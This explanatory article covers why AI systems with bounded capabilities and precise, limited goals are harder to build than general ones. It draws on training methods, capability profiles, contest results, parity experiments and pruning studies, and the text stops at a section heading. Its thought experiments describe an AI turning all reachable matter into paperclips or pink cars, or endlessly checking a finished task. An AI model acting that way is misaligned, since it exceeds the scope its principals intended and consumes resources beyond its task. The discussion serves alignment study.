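# Why bounded AI capabilities and precise goals are harder to specify than open-ended ones

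## What it means to bound a capability or a goal

People who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system can limit what it is able to do and what goal it pursues. A developer might want a model that is expert in biology but no help to someone making a weapon, or a household robot that makes one cup of coffee and then stops. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, have argued for more than a decade that such limits are harder to impose than they look. Over the same period, companies have built systems that are good at many things without first listing them.

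### How developers train a model

Almost all modern AI uses neural networks, mathematical structures made of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes training as repeatedly tweaking these weights to improve a numerical score. The score is usually a loss, which measures error, so lower is better. For example, a network that labels photographs outputs a probability for each possible label, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the correct one. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats the process with more photographs. The network learns to recognise a cat through these adjustments, without anyone writing instructions for doing so.

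Language models begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the standard form: the model, with weights θ, assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and training makes the probabilities of the actual tokens as high as possible. Written as a loss over T tokens, that is

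L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

This is the pretraining loss, and its exponential is the perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. This is equivalent, on average, to guessing among four equally likely options.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which the base model Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

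To make this useful, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which needs no answers to copy. The model produces an output, which receives a number called the reward, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible continuations, and training tries to raise the expected total reward of texts drawn from it.

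When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the check supplies the reward. When no program can, developers ask people which of several answers they prefer, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and use its score as the reward. Lambert writes that this second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, emerged mainly to solve "hard-to-specify problems", meaning those whose goal nobody has managed to write down.

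### Capability profiles

A capability profile is a system's pattern of high and low abilities across different domains. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains its use with the example of a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict whether they will clear a bar at any given height, but we can predict very little from knowing that they cleared 85% of past attempts if we don't know how high the bars were. The paper's method grades test questions from 0 to 5 on how much each demands of 18 abilities, such as working memory, and then uses a system's results to infer the level of demand at which it starts to fail.

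Other groups divide capabilities differently. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, written at Google DeepMind, propose ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and would rate each system by the percentage of a sample of adults that it outperforms. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.) Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also use ten domains but average them into one score, which was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58% for its later GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging, and the objection is sound for anyone interested in limits, because a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90%, which would hide a zero that the designer might have wanted.

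Researchers call the capability profiles of current AI systems jagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes systems that do very well on some difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Jaggedness is different from bounded capability, which a system has when it is strong where its developers want strength and reliably weak in other domains they have named. Jagged profiles mostly result from training without anyone choosing them. Prunty and colleagues found more variation across abilities than across model families in the six AI systems they profiled, which is not what one would expect if each company were choosing its own pattern.

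The word "reliably" also matters because a weakness found in testing may disappear in use, where the trained network is only one part of the system. Burnell and colleagues point out that measured ability depends on the tools and software around the model. Failure at long multiplication is not evidence of a bound if anyone can connect the model to a program that multiplies. The bounds in proposals for deliberately limited systems, such as the "spiked" profiles Mateusz describes in *Bounded AI might be viable*, therefore have to hold for the whole system.

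A training objective can be called broad if it is a well-defined score that does not specify which abilities will result. The pretraining loss, for example, is an exact formula, but it has no term for chemistry, tact or arithmetic.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. If so, the data and the loss together determine a model's capabilities. Developers still lack a way to predict those capabilities in advance. They can forecast a large model's loss from small models with a simple formula, but Lourie and colleagues cite a result that as few as 39% of individual tasks improve reliably with scale. Some abilities appear abruptly or get worse before they get better, and for these, as *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream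 Tasks* (2025) explains, a trend fitted to small models breaks down at larger sizes.

### Precision and scope

Discussions of AI often confuse two properties of goals, precision and scope. A precise goal is specified fully enough that no interpretation is needed to decide whether an outcome meets it, while a loosely specified goal leaves part of its meaning to the judgement of whoever pursues it. A limited-scope goal is one an agent can complete, and should be able to complete with limited time, resources and side effects. An open-ended goal has no point of completion and no limit on how much of the world it concerns. Precision and scope vary independently, so there are four combinations.

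| | Limited scope | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | "Sort these thousand names into alphabetical order" | "Maximise the number of paperclips" |
| Loosely specified | "Make me a decent cup of coffee" | "Help humanity to flourish" |

Sorting a list of names ends when the names are in order, which a few lines of code can check. The paperclip goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, is nearly as easy to check. Someone has to decide what counts as a paperclip, including how small one can be, and after that it is a matter of counting. But the goal has no end, because no count is ever enough and all matter within reach could be made into wire. The coffee order takes only five minutes and some beans, but it is harder to check because "decent" covers requirements the speaker never mentions, including the strength, the temperature and not stealing the milk. Helping humanity to flourish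 is vague about what would count as success and has no end.

The best-known example of a dangerous goal, "make as many paperclips as possible", is both precise and open-ended, so it is easy to blame the wrong property for the danger. "Make a hundred paperclips" is just as precise but limited in scope. "Make as many paperclips as people have a use for" is less precise but also sets a limit, provided that the system judges usefulness as people would. Loose wording can imply many unstated limits, but these limits work only as well as the interpreter understands them.

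Scope also depends on more than wording, because a system given a phrase that describes a finite job can still pursue something with no end. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, one of a series of notes by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes testing whether bounded effort can satisfy a goal or whether the goal becomes "more and more fulfillable using more and more effort." *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats it as an open problem how to get a powerful system to carry out the finite-sounding goal "paint all cars pink" without filling every region of space it could ever reach with pink cars.

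Limits on goals are in principle separate from limits on abilities. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what its ultimate goal can be, a view known as the orthogonality thesis. A general assistant asked to fix one spelling mistake has wide abilities and a tiny task. In practice, though, limiting the goal makes it possible to limit the ability, because a system with only small tasks may need only modest abilities, as Yudkowsky observed in *Limited AGI*.

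### Where the question arose

The argument developed in a dispute over what kind of advanced AI to build. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed a charity that hoped to design a safe goal for a superhuman AI to maximise. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if the charity had a formal argument for its goal and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it, because a complex plan with no opportunity for correction usually fails. He proposed instead software that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

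Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the debate to general readers and distinguished a "genie", which carries out commands one at a time, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term aims. Yudkowsky's notes of 2016 and 2017 considered the genie as possibly safer to build, though Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that a general system has no separate modules for different subjects that a designer could set to different strengths. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, was more hopeful. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services, each of which, in the summary that Sotala (2020) quotes, delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. He also held that a system can keep firmly to a task that no one has formally specified, as in the cup of coffee example.

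When Drexler wrote, industry practice seemed to support him. Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were separate AIs, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of his work said there was no reason for anyone to write a single AI that did both jobs. Since then, developers have made general systems the strongest ones, and the same model converses in many languages, writes software and answers graduate-level science questions. Anyone who wants a limited system that is also among the strongest must now usually start with a general one and restrict it.

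There are practical reasons to bound capabilities and goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Many of these systems also work as agents, using web browsers and other tools to pursue goals that users type in ordinary language. Most of these goals are loosely specified, and whether they are limited in scope depends on how the agent interprets them.

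### Three claims

The idea that open-ended systems are easier to build than bounded ones contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

Claim 1: General ability is easier to train than a chosen capability profile.

Claim 2: A goal that is precise and also right is harder to write than a goal that leaves room for judgement.

Claim 3: A goal that stops is harder to install than a goal that does not.

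Claim 1 applies when the wanted ability is broad, or when it draws on the same knowledge as an unwanted one, as vaccine design and weapon design both draw on the biology of viruses. The claim does not mean that narrow systems are hard to make. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do the task better than people do. A chess program, for example, is superb at chess but can't do anything else, and its developers get that limit without any extra work.

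In claim 2, a goal is "right" if the best possible fulfilment of it is what its writer meant. This is the difficult condition to meet, since anybody can write a precise goal. In chess, the rules define checkmate, so the precise goal is also the right one, but the claim concerns the many aims for which no such rule exists. Loose goals also have less of an advantage than it first appears, since "make me a decent cup of coffee" is easy to write only because it leaves the hard part to the system that must interpret it.

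Describing an end point does not ensure that a system will stop there, so Claim 3 can hold even though ordinary programs stop all the time. Arbital suggests that a limited task may be easier to describe than an open-ended one: an adequate account of "cure cancer" that rules out killing the patients, though still difficult, might be simpler than an account of everything people value. To illustrate the problem of stopping, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be entirely certain that it counted correctly, so one more check always raises the probability of success slightly, and nothing in the goal gives it a reason to stop checking.

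## How one broad objective produces general capability

Claim 1, that general ability is easier to train than a chosen capability profile, depends on a property of the pretraining loss. By lowering one average error, a developer can produce abilities that nobody listed. The loss averages over tokens, and a single token contributes

ℓₜ = −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

This is zero when the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability approaches zero.

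### What predicting a word involves

Suppose the training text includes these three sentences, and the model has to predict the last word of each.

- "The jar held 47 beans, Ana dropped in 38 more, and the total came to 85."
- "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou."
- "Tom had asked for a bicycle every week since March, so when he unwrapped the socks he looked disappointed."

A model that had learned only grammar could predict that the first sentence ends in a number. If it spread its probability evenly over the 90 two-digit numbers, its loss on that token would be log 90, or about 4.5. A model that can add might give "85" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. In the second sentence, grammar and context narrow the ending to the name of a city, and the model needs a fact about West Africa to narrow it further. In the third, "pleased" would be as grammatical as "disappointed",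 and socks are a reasonable present, so predicting the right word depends on keeping track of what Tom wanted.

A network could also lower its loss by memorising answers. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large network could store every sum. But there are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and most never appear in the training text. To predict those sums in new text, the network needs some method of adding. The formula doesn't specify which method, and a rough shortcut that gets the size and the last digit right will remove much of the error.

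Many of these methods also help predict text far beyond the sentence that prompted them. Working out whom "he" refers to helps in predicting novels, contracts and arithmetic problems, so all three push the weights in a similar direction. Training pushes the weights much less toward a skill that matters for very few tokens. If addition affected one token in a million, learning it would lower the average loss by less than five millionths.

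Developers choose the training text, the size of the network and the amount of computation. They can influence which abilities the network develops, for instance by adding more computer code to the text, but they never specify those abilities directly. MIRI's essay *The Problem* describes such systems as "grown" and quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that people designed only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution."

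Training a model to predict text limits how well it can perform, because people make mistakes when they write. A perfect predictor of weak students' homework would reproduce their errors. Reinforcement learning can exceed this limit by rewarding answers that pass a check, whether or not anyone has written them before. This objective is also broad, since requiring a program to pass its tests doesn't specify how to write it.

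### Hand-built strategies against general training

OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, which gave it a chance to compare general training with specialised engineering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei, Saraiva and colleagues, 2025) describes three systems. The first, o1, is a general language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-designed contest strategy. The third, o3, is a later general model with more reinforcement learning and no such strategy.

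The o1-ioi strategy first split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote random inputs to test them, and the software grouped programs that gave the same outputs. A formula then ranked the groups, using weights that the engineers had tuned on earlier years' problems. Finally, a fixed rule chose which programs to submit, starting with the hardest subtask, up to the human contestants' limit of 50 per problem.

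The team gave o3 the original problem, sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had developed its own checking method. It would write a slow program that tried every possibility, then compare the answers with those of its faster program.

| System | Contest-specific parts | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
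| o1 | None | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, training only | Extra programming practice | 1807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, complete | Extra practice and hand-built strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | None | 2724 | 395.64 |

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the hand-built strategy for choosing which programs to submit helped o1-ioi, since 50 submissions picked at random would have scored 156 on average. But when the team raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the strategy, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the roughly 360 points needed for a gold medal. The model had therefore been writing many good programs that the strategy failed to pick.

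OpenAI had trained o3 for longer, and the version that took the IOI test had also seen newer data, so the results can't separate the effect of dropping the strategy from the effect of a stronger model. That would have required running o3 both with and without the o1-ioi strategy. The comparison does show that one round of general improvement improved performance more than the specialised work on the previous model. The general improvement also helped with other work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points.

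Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, described this pattern in a 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtook the hand-built ones.

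The bitter lesson is about general methods, which can produce very narrow systems, though people often cite it as a reason to expect general systems. MIRI recounts that AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to far beyond any human player in three days, without seeing any human games. Its learning method was general, but it could only play Go. There must be another reason why companies now apply such methods to everything at once.

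### General models in 2026

According to The Decoder, OpenAI reached a gold-level score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics with a group of general models rather than one built for the contest. The best of them had already reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it without modification.

Specialised engineering still helps, particularly with weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-built method of grouping and ranking programs that brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, up to gold level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NVIDIA fine-tuned a general model on contest problems and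 ran it during the 2026 IOI under the contestants' time and submission limits. The model scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

That system was built for the contest, although it began as a general model. The team later ran the same kind of contest-trained model with a less tailored procedure for choosing submissions. It averaged 521.72 over five runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the final adjustments for the 2026 contest may have added about 14 points, or nothing. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, the general model GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points. The specialized NVIDIA model, which was trained on GLM-5.2's solutions, earned 59.4% and remained behind until the team added its procedure for testing and resubmitting programs.

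Mathematics provides clearer cases of general models working without specialised help. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, which the company had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given software to search through proof strategies. In July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry, with the help of Fable 5. Anthropic had released this model to the public only a few weeks earlier, according to *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* in Monash Lens.

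Other results combine a general model with specialised software. Anthropic used what it calls a general-purpose internal research model to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A team of agents finished in just under two weeks, but they worked in Prove2Me, a platform that kept a searchable description of each theorem so they could find and reuse earlier results.

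The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026 is harder to classify. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogy before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." It is unclear whether Anthropic had tuned that version of Claude for mathematics, so the unit distance result is better evidence for generality.

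### Why general systems came first

One explanation is that feedback on competence is plentiful. Errors in arithmetic, geography and judging people's motives all raise the same loss, and a program that fails its tests earns no reward. MIRI adds that long tasks in a large and surprising world go wrong in ways that nobody can list beforehand, so success depends on general skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. Training provides no comparable signal that an ability is unwanted. Learning virology lowers the loss on virology papers even if the developer does not want the model to have that knowledge.

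This explanation works best where answers are easy to check. Even in programming, feedback takes work to arrange. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems, but only 3,219 had tests reliable and fast enough for reinforcement learning. Their training method also requires problems of the right difficulty, because the model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail.

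Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That covers a great deal, including much of AI research, but it leaves out many ordinary jobs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding". There is no test suite for a wedding plan, and the guests' reactions come too late for another attempt.

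Another explanation is that practice in one subject improves performance in others. The unit distance proof, for example, applied algebraic number theory to a question about points in a plane. A model that had learned only plane geometry would have lacked the necessary tools. The reuse of a champion mathematics model in a programming contest also fits this explanation, though the two subjects are closely related.

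Evidence for wider transfer is weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast as before in April 2024. It notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, only came out that September, and even a close match in timing would not show that practice on checkable problems caused the broader gains.

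The strength of general models also has a commercial explanation. A company that trains one general model can sell it to programmers, hospitals and accountants, and spread the cost of training over all of them. MIRI points out that the leading companies openly aim for AI that can do anything a human can, and that there is high demand for systems that can pursue long-term objectives. If companies fund general models because they sell, those models are strong partly because of that investment.

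The NVIDIA experiments help separate the commercial advantage from the technical one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on contest problems raised the small model's score on the 2025 IOI from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly above the score of an untuned general model from the same family that uses about 18 times as many weights for each token. Specialising therefore works very well for a model of a fixed size. But the small specialist started from a general model that NVIDIA had already trained and learned from solutions written by another company's general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Such specialists are cheap to build largely because general models already exist. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were not built from general models in this way.

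### The comparison with computer chips

Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the move to general AI systems will continue for much the same reason that computers replaced single-purpose circuits. In the 1970s, some video games, including Breakout, ran on circuits built for that one game. Today a microwave oven and an electric toothbrush each contain a Turing-complete chip, meaning one that can run any program, and a program for the particular job. In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Shapira calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take any goal as input and choose actions that effectively steer the future towards it. He thinks one such machine will replace today's separate tools, which he sees as clumsy ways of steering towards outcomes.

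One reader objected that the definition fails because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no method of optimising beats blind search when averaged over all possible functions. Most possible goals are arbitrary arrangements of atoms, and nothing is good at achieving those. Shapira replied that most possible computer programs are equally useless, yet general chips are still useful for the ones people want to run. The reply is fair, but it somewhat weakens the analogy. It is a mathematical fact that a Turing-complete chip can run every program, given enough time and memory, whereas people have to test a given AI to find out how many of the goals they care about it can achieve.

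A computer engineer raised a more practical objection. General chips replaced specialized ones because their logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable, so the chip in a toothbrush can carry out millions of unnecessary operations and still work. AI systems are much less dependable. The engineer also described a water heater whose designer did not trust even the chip and added a fuse that cuts the power if the chip leaves the heating element on. Shapira saw no reason to expect an unreliable component in advanced AI and predicted that general systems would be at least as reliable as narrow ones.

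The engineer is right on this point about current models, whose capabilities are still uneven. This is partly because of how they learn. Pretraining most strongly improves skills that affect many tokens, and reinforcement learning improves skills that someone has found a way to check. Neither process is designed to produce even capabilities. Some failures also come from design details that users never see. For example, earlier language models often miscounted the letters in a word because they received the word as one or two tokens instead of as a sequence of letters.

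A pretrained model is also harder to limit to one job than a general-purpose chip. The chip does nothing until someone installs a program, so the maker of a microwave oven gets a narrow product by installing a narrow program. A pretrained model already contains knowledge of chemistry, law and human motives when the developer first gives it a job, and giving it a narrow job does not remove that knowledge.

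## Building a system that is strong in one domain only

A developer who wants a model that can write programs but cannot do chemistry or law could train a new network on programming alone, or take a general model and remove the parts that programming does not need. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both approaches, mostly on problems small enough to inspect, and found a different obstacle to each.

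### Learning a hard task without its easier parts

Their training experiments use parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Each example has 64 ordinary bits and four extra bits that act as switches. Each switch selects its own four ordinary bits, with no overlap, and the network has to learn from examples which four. When only one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of that switch's four bits. When all four are on, it is the parity of all 16 selected bits, and the other 48 ordinary bits are irrelevant.

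| Switch | Its four bits | Number of ones | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 1 1 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 1 1 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | All 16 bits | 9 | 1 |

With only switch B on, the answer is 0. With all four on, the answer is 1, because there are nine ones in total, an odd number. Taking the parity of the four parities already worked out (1, 0, 1 and 1) gives the same answer, because they contain three ones.

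Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, which differed only in their random starting points, on an equal mixture of the four small tasks and the 16-bit composite. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite, typically after no more than 200 million. The team then trained 40 networks on the composite alone. None learned it within two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on the mixture.

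The 16-bit parity is hard to learn directly because knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the answer. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 can still only guess, because the last bit is as likely to be 1 as 0 and it decides the answer. A network that has picked out only some of the right bits therefore scores no better than one that has picked out none, and the loss gives almost no indication of how to adjust the weights. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Training does not try these sets one by one, but the numbers give some idea of why the small tasks are learnable and the large one is not. Once a network can compute the four small parities, it only has to compute the parity of those four results to solve the composite task.

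If this explanation is right, a network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) should have an advantage, because the first layer can compute the small parities and the second can combine them. The 27 successes came from networks of this type. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took much longer. Widening the single layer until the network had about as many weights as the two-layer version did not help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even the one-layer networks learned faster from the mixture than from the composite alone. They have no second layer to combine the small parities, so broad training must also help in some other way, which the experiments do not identify.

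This is a clear case of Claim 1, since the narrower ability was harder to train than the broader set, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", doubt that the effect is always so strong in real tasks, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Parity is close to a worst case, since most skills give partial credit. For example, a chess program that has learned only to protect its queen already wins more games.

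The mixture that worked was also narrow, containing five tasks about the same 16 bits. The networks needed training data that included the easier steps, and a developer who knew those steps could supply them and nothing else. The steps are obvious for parity, but for programming they might include arithmetic, English and some idea of what users want from a payroll system. Nobody has a complete list of them, and training on everything avoids the need for one.

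### Cutting a general network down

The other approach would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. A developer could then delete the neurons for unwanted skills, a method called pruning. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks that had no bits in common. Each family had three three-bit tasks and a nine-bit composite. They wanted to remove a network's ability to do one composite task while keeping its ability to do the other.

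The researchers disabled each neuron in turn and measured how much the loss on the wanted composite changed. They then permanently deleted neurons, starting with those that had made the least difference. Afterwards, they trained the networks for 1,000 more steps, which was too few to learn a composite from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

In many networks, the unwanted composite task partly recovered, even after the team had pruned as heavily as it could without losing the wanted one. Some neurons mattered to both families of tasks, although the tasks were unrelated. Michaud and colleagues call such tasks entangled. How entangled the tasks were depended heavily on the network's random starting point, and in some networks the same pruning removed the unwanted composite completely.

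The team got better results by preparing the network before pruning. They trained it further on the wanted composite and added a penalty to the loss L, so that training minimised

L(θ) + λR(θ), where R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with two weights, 3 and 4, adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to R. Halving both weights lowers R by 2.5, and halving them again lowers it by another 1.25, so the reduction stays proportional to how far the weights shrink. If the penalty were the sum of the squares, the same amount of shrinkage would lower R less and less as the weights approached zero, and many weak neurons would remain. The group penalty keeps shrinking the weights of a neuron that the wanted task does not use until they are almost zero. Neurons that the task uses survive, because shrinking them would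 raise L. After 10,000 steps of this training, the team could prune more neurons without harming the wanted composite, and could not revive the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

They then tried pruning on more natural data, starting with handwritten digits, where the wanted domain was the even digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised 98.7% of all digits correctly. The team compared four ways of making a small network that reached 97% on even digits: training it from scratch, distillation (training it to match the large network's output probabilities), and two forms of pruning. Both forms of pruning gave a better trade-off between network size and the amount of data needed than the other methods. Among networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only pruned ones reached 97% consistently.

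The second test used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and the target domain was Python code. For a given model size and amount of Python code, pruning the model and then retraining it gave a lower loss than training a new model or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison doesn't count the enormous amount of text originally used to train Llama-3.2-1B, so it supports pruning for a developer who already has a general model. NVIDIA's contest specialists similarly took little compute to train because general models already existed.

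Choosing carefully what to prune mattered little. When Michaud and colleagues deleted parts of the Llama model at random, it did worse at first than when they deleted the parts that seemed least important for Python, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the carefully pruned model had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. They conclude that the model's Python skills do not seem to sit in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one their method can identify.

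Disabling every part of a language model in turn would take too long, so Michaud and colleagues estimated each part's importance with a quick calculation. The estimates matched the measured effect of disabling neurons fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80, but the correlation for channels was only 0.05, so choosing channels by estimated importance was nearly random. Retraining may also have rebuilt some of what random pruning destroyed. Michaud and colleagues add that their pruning method was simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

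A larger gap for anyone who wants a bounded system is that the team tested whether the unwanted skill had gone only in the parity experiments. In the digit and Python experiments, they measured just the wanted skill. Pruning Llama is therefore an efficient way to make a small Python specialist, but that specialist might still answer questions about Roman history or toxic chemicals. Developers who need a model to be weak in a subject usually target that subject directly, by filtering it out of the training data or by using gradient masking to confine it to weights they can delete.

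### Narrow systems that succeed

Narrow systems such as AlphaFold do not start from a general model. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. At CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years, it beat the other methods by a significant margin, according to the review *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a public database of its predictions that covers more than 214 million protein sequences.

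AlphaFold reached high accuracy by learning only from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that scientists have measured. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how its developers then got more training data within the same domain. They used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 further sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. Training a new network on both these and the measured structures made it considerably more accurate.

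The system behind Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts is narrower than a language model, but it does more than forecast hurricanes, its best-known use. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone research, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google has no hurricane-specific model and uses the one that forecasts everyday weather. Forecasters previously needed two types of model. Coarse models of the whole atmosphere were best at predicting a storm's path, because global air currents steer it, while detailed local models were better at predicting its strength, which depends on processes near its core. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a single network that predicts both, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms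 from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The model has also done well in live use. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center's official review of the 2025 season, found that the model slightly outperformed the center's own forecasts of Atlantic storm paths at 12 to 72 hours. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model's lead had grown to as much as 30% for five-day forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific. On storm strength, the model only matched the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models did better.

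The hurricane model fits the parity result quite well. Its developers got excellent hurricane forecasts by training it on data about more than hurricanes. The broader data would help because 5,000 storms are few examples from which to learn how the whole atmosphere moves. But the model needed only weather data, not novels or computer code, so it has no knowledge of chemistry or law for a user to draw out.

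AlphaFold and the hurricane model share three advantages: clear scores, plenty of data within the subject, and little need for knowledge from outside it. For a storm's path, the error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the predicted and actual positions. Measuring it takes a little judgement, because Cangialosi and colleagues compare forecasts with a "best track" that analysts smooth by hand after the storm, but the meaning of a good forecast is clear. For proteins, developers can compare the predicted shape with a measured one.

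AI forecasting models need little outside knowledge partly because people had already put it into the training data. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained. People also apply outside knowledge when they use the forecasts. Individual models' predictions can change wildly from one run to the next, and Brown's specialists use experience, along with live data from aircraft and satellites, to decide which models to believe.

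Many jobs that sound narrow lack this third advantage. A tax adviser works in one field, but clients describe their divorces, house moves and failed businesses in ordinary language, and the right advice depends on understanding them. A model trained only on the tax code could not understand a client's email. To make it useful, a developer would have to add so much language and everyday knowledge that the result might not be very narrow. This may be why so many of the best narrow systems play games or make scientific predictions.

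### Whether competence comes in separable parts

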